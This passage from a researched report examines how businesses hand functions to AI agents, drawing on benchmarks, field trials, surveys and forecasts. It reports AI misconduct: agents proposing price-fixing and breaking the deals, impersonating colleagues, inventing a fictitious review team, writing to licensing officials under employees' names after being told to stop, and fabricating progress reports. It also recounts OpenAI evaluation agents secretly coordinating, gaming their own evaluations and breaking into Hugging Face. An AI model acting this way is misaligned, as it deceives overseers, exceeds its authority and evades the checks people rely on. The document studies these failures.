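|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answering invoice queries, reordering standard parts | Low | Small | No | Rarely |
| 2 | Writing software that has good automatic tests | Low to moderate | Varies | No | Sometimes |
| 3 | Choosing a new supplier, screening loan applicants | High, because results take months to appear | Moderate | Seldom | Often |
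| 4 | Licensing a chemical plant | High | Very large | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Deciding a contested court case | Very high, because people disagree about the right answer | Large | Sometimes | Yes |

Verification matters most because it affects two terms of the condition. Cheap checking lowers *v* and catches more mistakes, which lowers *e_A*. A need for physical presence raises *c_A*, since the organisation must buy a robot or keep paying a person to visit. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) builds on the observation that machines often struggle with the movement and perception that people find easy. In its model, human labour is certain to remain if at least one essential physical task is infinitely costly to automate, however much computing power the economy has.

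The need for an accountable person is different because no saving can remove it. If the law requires a person to approve every licence, *r* equals 1 whatever the review costs. Banerjee and Singh show that when AI is cheaper than every available person, a required minimum of human work also becomes the maximum. An office in that position would keep only the human approvals the rule requires, so officials could retain formal authority long after losing effective control.

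### What could reverse the order

A large *L* keeps high-stakes work with people only while their error rate is lower than AI's. If AI's error rate on safety licences fell to 0.5% after review, its full cost would drop to €755 and each transferred case would save €645, compared with €10.40 for an invoice query. The licensing office would then have the stronger reason to transfer work quickly, and its accountability rules would be the main obstacle.

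Shahidi and colleagues expect AI agents to be adopted first in high-stakes markets, including property, job search and investment. People already pay human agents there, so *c_H* is high, and software can spare them the effort of comparing thousands of options. This conflicts with the table less than it seems to, because much of the help they describe is search and analysis, which leaves the client at stage 1. Their reasoning also suggests that a home seller can delegate the decision sooner than a buyer, because the seller mostly weighs price against speed, while the buyer may care about dozens of things that are hard to put into words.

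The availability of data could also change the order. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which machines improve at a task as they collect data from doing it. If tasks are poor substitutes for one another, investment flows to tasks with little data, because they hold back the rest, and automation keeps spreading. If tasks substitute easily, investment may concentrate on tasks that already have plenty of data, and automation may never spread far beyond them. In that case, the functions in the first rows of the table would move, but those in later rows might not move at all.

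### Compute, integration and uninsurable loss

Even where the condition favours AI on average, three kinds of cost can delay a transfer, one of which is the cost of computing power. Banerjee and Singh assume that a more capable system need not cost much more to run. This fits ordinary software better than agents whose work improves the longer they compute. Shahidi and colleagues expect easy copying to push prices down, but they add that if quality depends on computing power, the price of an agent could rise with the stakes. A company in a €10 million lawsuit would pay for far more computing than one disputing a €50 invoice. If computing power is scarce, using it for one function also leaves less for others, so those where AI saves least may move later.

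Integration is a fixed cost. An organisation has to connect AI to its records, clean up its data and retrain its staff before it saves anything. If this costs the pump maker €100,000 and each invoice query saves €10.40, the company needs about 9,600 queries to recover the money. At 2,000 queries a year, that takes almost five years. An outside service with 500 such clients handles 9,600 queries in less than four days, though it still has to connect each client. Small organisations may go straight to stage 4 because they can't justify building their own system.

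The third obstacle is losses that nobody will insure. The condition uses an average loss, which is a good guide only if mistakes are spread out, and copies of the same system may all make the same mistake at once. Hadfield and Koh cite the 2010 "Flash Crash", when share values fell by about $1 trillion in 15 minutes and automated trading probably worsened the fall.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance a year of losing €1 million to an AI error. If the errors are independent, the insurer pays about €10 million a year and would very rarely pay more than €20 million. If all the firms rent the same AI system and it fails for all of them at once, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and €1 billion in the other. The average is the same, but few insurers could survive the bad year, so they might exclude AI errors from their policies or charge much more than the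 average loss of €10,000 per firm. A small company that couldn't survive losing €1 million would then have good reason to leave the function with people, even if AI were cheaper in almost every year.

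## Tests and field trials of businesses run by AI agents

Whether it is worthwhile to hand a job to AI agents depends on how often they get it wrong and how much help they need. Researchers measure both in controlled tests, where every agent gets the same tasks. Field trials in real businesses are harder to compare, but they reveal problems that test designers would not have thought of.

### Simulated firms and freelance projects

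Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents, built the test that comes closest to running a whole business. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which an agent runs a vending machine in a year-long simulation, ordering stock, setting prices, negotiating with suppliers and paying a daily fee. Some suppliers try to take advantage of the agent, deliveries arrive late or not at all, and customers demand refunds. The score is the agent's final balance, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000, a figure calculated from earnings of roughly $206 a day for 302 days rather than taken from a person's actual score.

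In August 2026, Andon Labs published results from a competitive version of the simulation, in which three models from different developers ran rival vending machines on a busy San Francisco street and could email one another under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. That is about 18% of the $63,000 estimate, but the comparison is rough because the estimate is for a machine without rivals. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, proposed a minimum price to the others and soon sold below it. Agreements between competitors on minimum prices are illegal in the United States and most other countries, but the score counts only money, so an agent that fixed prices successfully would have scored higher.

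Other tests give agents separate tasks. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) simulates a software company with a chat system, shared files and project boards, and uses language models to play the colleagues. Agents get 175 tasks typical of programmers, project managers and finance staff, with partial credit for intermediate steps. In the paper's 2025 revision, the best agent finished 30% of them. One agent could not find the right colleague in the chat system, so it gave another user that colleague's name and continued the task.

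*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 freelance projects, in fields such as animation, architecture and data analysis, that clients had paid people to do. The projects had taken those people about 29 hours on average. Evaluators compared each AI result with the professional's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025 the best agent passed on 2.5% of the projects. Newer models would probably score higher on both tests, but the gap between 30% on office tasks and 2.5% on freelance projects shows that an agent can do a fair number of office tasks and still almost never deliver a whole project that a client would pay for.

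### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, compares systems by the length of the tasks they can finish. It times skilled people on each task, runs the AI system on the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the system's success rate to the time people needed. The time horizon is the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. In simplified form, the curve is

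chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*k*)

where *t* is the time a skilled person needs, *h* is the horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Take a horizon of 16 hours and a *k* of 1 (an invented value). The system would then complete 80% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks. It would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person about ten minutes.

In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview as "at least 16 hours". It had earlier estimated around three hours for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the Mythos figure is a lower bound. In June 2026 it published figures for GPT-5.6 Sol but did not regard them as robust. This measure therefore cannot show how far the newest systems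 have advanced.

METR's tasks are mostly software problems with a clear finish, and the agent starts each one fresh, so a 16-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can run a shop for 16 hours. A shop manager makes dozens of small decisions a day. Most take a few minutes, but Tuesday's order depends on what the manager remembers about Monday's. At 99% reliability, a manager who makes 50 such decisions a day gets one wrong every two days on average, and the consequences depend largely on whether anyone notices.

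### Vending machines in offices

Anthropic and Andon Labs began their field trials with a snack shop. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the shop in the first phase consisted of a small refrigerator, some stackable baskets and an iPad for self-checkout in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop under the nickname Claudius and had to maintain the stock, set prices and avoid bankruptcy. The shop lost money. Staff talked Claudius into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and at one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

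A later report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), covers the second phase, in which the shop did much better. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the shop expanded to New York and London. Anthropic had switched to newer models, but it had also given the agent, Claudius, better tools. Claudius could now see what each item had cost, check suppliers' websites in a browser and collect payment before ordering. Anthropic also required it to check prices and delivery dates with its research tools before quoting them. Prices rose and waits got longer, but the quotes became realistic. Anthropic concludes that "bureaucracy matters" and counts this requirement among its most effective changes.

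The agent made the day-to-day decisions, but most of the improvement came from Anthropic's staff, who studied its mistakes and rewrote its instructions, as managers do in a firm run by written procedures.

Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Cash set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But Cash approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused, and refunds tripled while store credits doubled. Anthropic suspects that the business made money in spite of its chief executive. Both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots, which fits the argument that a copy of an agent adds little as a checker of its work. A third agent, which only designed and ordered merchandise, was more useful, partly because its job was clearly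 separate.

Some of the remaining mistakes could have been expensive. Claudius and Cash both approved a contract to sell onions in January at a price fixed in advance, before a staff member pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius offered an employee a security job at $10 an hour, which was below California's minimum wage, although it had no authority to hire anyone. These cases bear on the cost condition, because the loss from one such error could outweigh the gains from many days of good snack orders. People caught these mistakes and also restocked the fridge. Claudius could not make payments, so a person checked every purchase. Buying was therefore at stage 2. Pricing was mostly at stage 3, because Claudius set most prices without review.

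Andon Labs ran similar machines elsewhere, and its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven of them in the offices of AI companies and related firms, with more than $14,000 in sales. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, despite regular intervention by Andon Labs' staff, who also handled refunds by hand. One agent announced a "Happy Hour" in which $50 of store credit cost $1. A customer ordered 1,000 of these credits, and the agent let him pay the $1,000 bill with the credit he was buying, which left him about $49,000 to spend. In the same promotion, the agent agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. It later asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled the orders.

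Another agent gave a false answer that matters more for anyone who wants to supervise such a business. When a co-founder of Andon Labs asked who made sure that prices were fair, the agent described a pricing and finance team that did not exist. It claimed that at least two team members reviewed every change, and when asked for names, it gave four. An auditor who relied on the agent's description of its controls would have found them adequate.

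Both reports describe models from 2025. In June 2026 Lukas Petersson, the chief executive of Andon Labs, told Fortune that the machine at Anthropic now ran so well that he doubted humans could do much better. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also describes a less successful trial, in which about 25 Fortune journalists asked an agent called Vendo to buy supplies for a conference and tried to trick it. Vendo refused to order firearms and rejected a forged letter on hotel letterhead. But under dozens of simultaneous requests it lost track of orders, recorded some items as bought when they weren't, and ordered everything the night before the conference. The goods arrived just in time. Vendo also refused a journalist's request to shut itself down and hand control to a human, much as a shop assistant should refuse to close the shop because a customer says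 so. It matters more whether an agent obeys the people entitled to stop it, and Andon Labs' 2025 report found no case of an agent resisting a shutdown.

### A shop and a café

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a gift shop, Andon Market, in San Francisco. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an agent named Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card. Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, designed the brand, picked the stock, set prices and opening hours, and chose the staff.

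Much of the daily business seems to have run at stage 3. In *On Running a Real Business*, Luna says it ordered tinned seafood and greeting cards, made art consignment deals and changed the staff schedule without prior human approval. But an agent's account of its own independence is weak evidence. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that Luna also claimed to have signed the lease, which legally required a human notary.

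The shop's first dismissal shows more clearly who decided what. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that an employee had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. It gave warnings and arranged extra training, but took no contractual action. Andon Labs eventually told it to search its memory for the policy and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Petersson said that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. Formally this was stage 2, since the AI proposed the dismissal and people approved it. But Andon Labs also chose when to raise the question and how to frame it, so it had much of the effective control too.

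The clerks also had some control. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a clerk named Felix, who told *IEEE Spectrum*, "It's almost like I'm running the store". He sometimes ignores Luna's instructions to check something in the back because he does not want to leave the sales floor unattended. Luna also keeps mistaking an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asking him to pick it up. Felix still calls Luna a decent manager and praises its flexibility about time off.

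By September, according to an SFGate reporter, Luna's $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000, and revenue was far below the cost of tokens, the units of text by which AI developers charge. The true loss is probably larger, because Andon Labs presumably pays some bills outside Luna's budget. Five months' rent would account for $37,500 of the $40,000 drop, leaving almost nothing for stock, tokens or the wages of two full-time employees. The lease commits Andon Labs to $270,000 over three years, even if the shop fails.

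Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm the same month. *Would you take orders from a chatbot?* (Farrant, 2026) reports that an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, handles everything from hiring staff to ordering supplies, while human baristas make the coffee. Andon Labs signed this lease too, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). The company formally employs the baristas and describes the café as a way to find failures rather than a commercial venture.

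Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of how Mona, the AI agent, ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using a high-speed oven until they explained that the eggs would probably explode. To avoid fresh tomatoes spoiling, it bought 22.5 kg of canned ones for the sandwiches. The baristas put its strangest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them.

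Mona made a more serious mistake when it emailed the alcohol licensing department under the names of Andon Labs employees, reasoning that officials would answer a human faster. After Andon Labs told it to stop, it did the same under a different employee's name, PYMNTS reports. A false name on official correspondence can lead to a business losing its licence and can implicate the person named, whereas a wasted tray of eggs costs a few dollars.

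The café took in more than $5,700 in its first weeks, but by then it had less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The barista is human* (2026) attributes much of the spending to one-time set-up costs and mentions the hope that the café would eventually make money. It had not done so by November, when *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported fewer than ten purchases on most days. Many of the early customers probably came only once, to see a café run by AI.

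Tuutti also reports that Mona's token costs match or exceed the day's revenue on many days. Mona may still be cheaper than a human manager, as AI management is expected to be, but cost too much for a café with almost no customers. If an average purchase is worth $8 (an invented figure), ten purchases bring in $80, and a token bill of about that size would be well below a full-time manager's daily wage.

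### Invented progress reports

The journalist Evan Ratliff founded HurumoAI, a startup in which AI agents held nearly all the office jobs (Rock-Torcivia, 2026, *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents*). He made himself chief executive alongside an agent called Kyle, and gave other agents the posts of technology chief, head of marketing, head of personnel and junior sales associate. Each agent had its own email address, phone number and account on the chat service Slack. Their main goal was to create an app.

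The agents regularly reported work that had never happened. The technology chief announced that mobile performance had risen by 40%, although nobody had done any development. Kyle claimed a Stanford degree and told people that the company had raised a seven-figure investment. Ratliff estimates that the agents invented about 10% of what they told him. Once an agent had made something up, the claim stayed in its memory and the agent later treated it as fact. Luna had the opposite problem and failed to recall its real attendance policy. Neither trial had the accurate memory that a business needs to learn from its results.

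When false reports look like true ones, checking every report can take up most of the time that automation saves, even if only 10% are false. If the agents sent Ratliff 40 reports a day and each took ten minutes to check (both figures are invented), he would need almost seven hours to find the four false ones. In practice, he found that being the only human executive made more work for him, because he constantly had to verify what the agents had done. They also tended to stop working unless he prompted them.

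The marketing agent supervised a human intern. The agents gave her tasks and then lost track of them. The marketing agent dismissed her by voicemail, then messaged her as if she still worked there. When Ratliff joked about a company outing, the agents exchanged more than 150 messages about venues and dates in two hours and used up $30 of computing credit before he shut them down.

In a highly structured environment, the company's agents built a working prototype within three months. The app, called Sloth Surf, browses the web on behalf of people who want to procrastinate and emails them a summary. By May 2026 it had some users but no revenue, and Kyle's pitches to investors had failed. LinkedIn had also banned all of the agents under its rules against bots. A company that sells through a platform with such rules needs a human to hold the account.

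### Claims of companies without humans

Petersson describes Andon Labs' businesses as having no human decision-makers, by which he means that agents make the management decisions while people do the physical work. Even this narrower claim is overstated, because people at Andon Labs prompted, reviewed and carried out the dismissal in San Francisco, and they set the conditions under which both businesses operate. He also told Fortune that the Stockholm café had passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities, but Andon Labs employs the staff, so the inspection is poor evidence that an AI agent could take on an employer's duties.

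Petersson has an interest in the answer, because in September 2026 Andon Labs announced Pion, a platform on which other people can hand a business over to its agents. The company's wish to publicise failures partly offsets this interest. It presents itself as a safety tester and reports embarrassing details that it could have kept quiet.

The company ClawBank makes the stronger but unverified claim that its agent Manfred runs a "zero-human company". A company registration would show who founded the business and who is responsible for it, and bank records would show who can move its money. In Andon Labs' trials, comparable details about leases and employment showed that people were involved.

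### An organisation that nobody planned

In the trials, people assigned the roles, but in July 2026 a large group of agents organised itself without permission. OpenAI was running internal cybersecurity evaluations with about 1,200 agents, which it had meant to keep isolated from one another. Törnberg (2026) recounts in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* that the agents found an unauthorised way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They shared discoveries, divided up tasks and developed common conventions. They also worked together to manipulate their own evaluations, and about 700 helped break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get information about the evaluation system.

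METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the findings for 7 to 13 July and describes efforts that the agents coordinated over several days. Three investigators worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, according to the opening of their report, which beSpacific (2026) reposted. That is a short time for so many messages, but the investigators came from outside the company and state that, apart from exceptions they mark, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

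The incident is good evidence that AI agents can form an organisation that nobody designed, with a division of labour and a goal of its own. It is much weaker evidence that they could form a business, because the group existed for only days, had no customers and did not have to cover its own costs. The agents also had closely related tasks, so they had an obvious reason to share what they learned.

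Even so, the July agents coordinated by the hundred, whereas agents in the shops forgot an intern's tasks. The difference is probably due partly to the models and partly to the work. Everything the July agents needed was digital, and they could test many of their ideas quickly, while Mona needed baristas to tell it that its eggs were useless. This fits the economists' expectation that AI will advance fastest where results are easy to check.

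In the five stages of transfer, somebody hands a function over, or at least buys it from outside. The July agents had some effective control over what they did together for several days, although nobody had handed them anything and they had no formal authority. Andon Labs had reported the year before that its operations agents worked under a chief executive agent for months without trying to overrule or sidestep it. An orderly chain of command among a few agents therefore does not guarantee that a much larger group working on other tasks will be orderly too. Törnberg argues that developers should test not only single agents but also the rules that groups of agents work under, for example by giving matched groups different rules.

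### How tests and trials compare

Both the tests and the trials show that agents can do many separate tasks well and still manage a business poorly. Their balances in *Vending-Bench 2* were far below the estimated human balance, and in the trials they made mistakes with canned tomatoes and forgot policies. Agents with a business goal may also break rules to reach it, for example by proposing a price agreement to simulated rivals or writing to real officials under someone else's name.

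Simulations leave out much of what went wrong in the real businesses. Vending-Bench has dishonest suppliers, but nothing like the *Wall Street Journal* reporters who took over a version of Claudius and persuaded it to give away its entire stock. A simulated machine also needs no alcohol licence, and its customers do not lose interest once the novelty wears off.

Conditions in the trials also skew the results. Staff at AI companies try to fool the machines in their offices, often several times a day, so an agent would probably do better in an ordinary office. But baristas, clerks and engineers quietly correct mistakes that would otherwise cost money, which makes the agents look more capable than they are. Some trials also used older models. Luna still ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in August 2026, when Andon Labs was already testing Claude Opus 5 in its simulation.

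The table shows how far each trial got on the scale of transfer.

| Trial | Mostly at stage 3 | What people kept | Who carried the risk | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, second phase | Setting prices, dealing with customers | Approving purchases, restocking, undoing bad deals | Anthropic and Andon Labs; the agent could not make payments | Loss-making weeks largely gone |
| Andon Market | Ordering stock, scheduling staff | Serving customers, reviewing the dismissal | Andon Labs, as tenant, employer and provider of the card | No profit |
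| Stockholm café | Ordering supplies, hiring | Making and serving coffee, correcting orders | Andon Labs, as tenant and employer | No profit by November 2026 |
| HurumoAI | Routine messages and reports | Checking results, keeping the agents at work | Ratliff, as founder and only human executive | No revenue by May 2026 |

The office vending machines also come close to stage 4. A company that lets Andon Labs put one in its kitchen gets its snacks from an outside supplier whose agents choose the stock and set the prices. But Andon Labs' staff intervened regularly in 2025, and supplying snacks is a very simple business. None of the trials replaced or tried to replace an existing institution.

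None of the trials included a similar business run by a human for comparison. Many new cafés and gift shops with human managers lose money in their first year, and nobody ran a shop like Andon Market with a human manager on the same street and the same budget. Petersson advises large companies to build a "shadow copy", an AI that runs the company in parallel, so that they can see where it fails. This could show whether an agent would have chosen a better supplier or spotted a late worker sooner, but not how customers and officials would have reacted to its decisions, since nobody would have carried them out. Petersson guesses that AI is ready to run a vending machine company now, and will be ready to run a retailer such as Walmart in about two years and health care in about five. Project Vend gives some support to the first guess, but a gift shop and a café that have yet to make a profit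 are very little evidence for the other two.

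## What surveys, company data and forecasts show

Andon Labs could follow every order its agents placed, but it ran only a handful of small businesses. Surveys cover thousands of firms in far less detail. One of the largest is *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), from the consultancy McKinsey, which sells advice on AI. It reports answers that 1,719 people in 97 countries gave in May and June 2026.

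### How far firms have adopted agents

Among respondents from organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40% said their organisation was scaling AI agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. McKinsey defined agents as systems that act in the real world and can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own, but it did not ask whether a person checks each step. A company could therefore report that it is scaling agents whether they draft refunds for approval (stage 2) or pay them out without review (stage 3).

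The US Census Bureau put the share of American firms using any AI at 22% in July 2026, whereas nearly nine in ten of McKinsey's respondents reported regular use. The samples differ greatly, since most American firms are small, while over a third of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue. The Bureau also broadened its question in November 2025, so a comparison with earlier results would mix real growth with the effect of the new wording.

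Profits have changed less than adoption. Only 37% of McKinsey's respondents said AI had increased their organisation's operating profit at all, about the same share as in 2025, although 80% said it made them personally more productive. So far, these answers give little support to the argument that competition favours AI-based organisations. About 6% of respondents attributed at least 5% of operating profit to AI and called its value significant. Nearly three quarters of this group had fundamentally redesigned workflows, compared with a quarter of the other respondents. That fits the precedent of factory electrification, but the group has only 92 members, and McKinsey selected them using respondents' own estimates of what AI had earned.

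Managers have also overestimated how soon AI would reduce their staff. In 2025, 32% expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% reported that it had. Now 39% expect cuts in the coming year. If they are overestimating by the same proportion, about 17% will report cuts.

Almost a third of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with coding agents. On Coase's question of whether firms make or buy, this is a small sign that agents bring work into existing firms, the opposite of stage 4.

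### Who still checks the code

Software companies record who wrote each change and who approved it, so their data show the review process in more detail than any survey. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. He measured output in pull requests, which are sets of changes to a program that developers submit for review before adding them to the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

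The company reached its target in the tenth month. An active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI probably did not cause all of this increase. When He and colleagues compared each developer's change with that of coworkers in the same months, they estimated a 1.46-fold increase. They regard these results as an upper bound for the industry, because the company did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new code repositories, where the gains were concentrated.

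The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that at least one human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers also commented on fewer pull requests, 21% compared with 39% before, and approved about half without comment in both periods.

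By the end, almost a third of changes had no human reviewer, although a developer had usually set the AI to work and may have read the result. Many of the others were nominally at stage 2. A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it carefully, but a reviewer with twice the load has less time to do so, and effective control may pass to the AI.

Even with less review, developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. These counts would not reveal security holes or code that nobody understands two years later.

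Human review was the bottleneck here, and the company largely bypassed it. A manager can remove a human check with a simple instruction, at least where no law requires the check, whereas a pump maker still has to wait for its castings to cool. The software company StrongDM has removed human code review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes its instructions to agents, which include the rule "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Other developers insist that a person must stay accountable at every step.

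Some bottlenecks in later stages of work are harder to remove. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined public records from the code-hosting site GitHub with data on AI use for more than 100,000 developers. They matched each developer who took up an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. Developers who had adopted every kind of tool, up to agents that work unattended, recorded 180% more commits (saved sets of changes) and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases (versions meant for users).

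Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows it. In the earlier example of two equally important tasks, unlimited amounts of the first task would then raise total output by only 26%, compared with a doubling at an elasticity of 0.5. They also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any. Either many of the extra apps are poor or people need time to find them, and the data cannot show which. The study leaves out software that companies write for internal use, so it would miss anything the McKinsey respondents who stopped buying software built instead.

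### What people kept in automated trading

Financial markets have the longest record of handing a market function to machines. Computers now decide the timing, size and price of a large part of all share orders. In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator, cited published estimates that high-frequency firms, which trade by computer within fractions of a second, typically accounted for half or more of American share volume. A broader definition that included investors who use software only to split up large orders would give a higher figure. Many of these programs follow formulas that people wrote, so the firms running them are not all AI-based organisations. Nobody approves individual orders, which puts execution at stage 3, but people choose the strategies, provide the capital, set the limits and switch the programs off.

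One of those human choices helped cause the flash crash of May 2010, a sudden fall in market prices. According to the regulators' joint report, a fund set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at a pace equal to 9% of the trading volume in the previous minute, whatever the price. Other computers began rapidly trading contracts among themselves, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster even though there were few real buyers. An automatic five-second halt on the futures exchange helped end the fall.

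Regulators responded by requiring stockbrokers to run automatic checks that block orders above set limits, rather than by putting people back into each trade. Each broker's chief executive must certify the controls once a year. Since 2013, American exchanges have also had to prevent trades outside a band around a share's recent price, and to pause trading if the price stays at the edge of that band. In the European Union, firms that trade by algorithm must be able to cancel all their open orders at once. Combining automatic checks with a named person who answers for them works partly because an exchange can stop for five minutes without much harm and cancel some of the worst trades afterwards. A benefits office that wrongly cuts off thousands of families cannot undo the damage so easily.

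### Whether people accept machine decisions

Job applicants care whether they are dealing with a person or a program, while share traders rarely do. In a Pew Research Center survey of about 11,000 American adults, published in 2023, 71% opposed letting AI make the final decision on hiring and 7% favoured it. Yet 47% thought AI would be better than people at treating all applicants alike, and only 15% thought it would be worse. Many of those opposed must therefore have objected for reasons other than unequal treatment.

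Human judges have a similar advantage. In experiments reported in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia described court proceedings to Americans, who rated a human judge as fairer than an AI judge when everything else was equal. The gap narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing and gave a decision that people could follow, and an AI judge with these features could seem as fair as a human judge without them. However, the cases were invented and participants had nothing to lose, so someone facing eviction might rate the judges differently.

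Both studies predate the AI agents that companies now use. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a more recent poll on a more general question, whether AI will make people better or worse at difficult decisions over the next 20 years. Among the American public, 37% expect it to make people better and 39% expect it to make them worse, while 58% of AI experts expect an improvement. None of this measures whether citizens would obey a tax office or court that had no human officials.

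### Four forecasts and what they define

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) in April and May 2026. AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published its latest round in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account of that round, reports 1,580 respondents and dates the survey to December 2024, well before the newest systems. The third set of forecasts comes from a few people at the AI Futures Project, in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and a later revision. In the table, a median is the year by which the forecasters in the middle of the group, or a single forecaster, gave the event a 50% chance.

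| Forecast by | Milestone | What has to be true | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | Most panel members agree that an AI system on sale beats a top-tenth professional at 90% or more of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour | Experts 2050, superforecasters 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
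| AI Impacts | High-level machine intelligence | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| AI Impacts | Full automation of labour | For every occupation, machines could be built that do the work better and more cheaply | 2098 |
| AI Futures Project | Automated coder | A leading AI developer would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work | Mid-2028 (Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast) |

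The two AI Impacts dates are 56 years apart, although machines that did every task more cheaply ought to be able to do every occupation, since occupations consist of tasks. The researchers who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so large. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys, along with the risk that optimists about the field are over-represented. This survey may under-represent optimists instead. Only 10% of those invited replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because their employers publish less at the conferences AI Impacts used to decide whom to invite. The date for high-level machine intelligence has also moved quickly, from 2059 in the 2022 survey to 2042.

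The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is divided too. The median expert gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 25% chance of arriving by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The panel's short-term forecasts may have been cautious. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, an AI would complete software tasks up to 3.4 hours long 80% of the time. METR reported 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview on May 8, before the survey closed.

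Kokotajlo's forecast rests on a calculation simple enough to repeat. In its August update, the AI Futures Project starts from the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo puts it at 2 now, assumes that the part above 1 doubles every five months, and guesses that an automated coder corresponds to a factor of 20. The time needed is

5 × log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

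which leads to about May 2028. If the present factor were only 1.04, roughly his lower bound, it would take some 44 months, until the spring of 2030. A large error about the present therefore shifts the date by less than two years, as long as the doubling continues. That condition carries most of the weight, and the evidence for it includes surveys in which Anthropic's employees estimated their own speed-up. The August update also states that its forecasts assume development as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

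### From capable systems to replaced institutions

All of these milestones could be reached without any institution handing over any of its functions. AI Impacts asks what machines could do, and the automated coder is defined by what a company would prefer if it had to choose. A company that did lay off its engineers would have automated one function, but it would still have owners, directors and customers.

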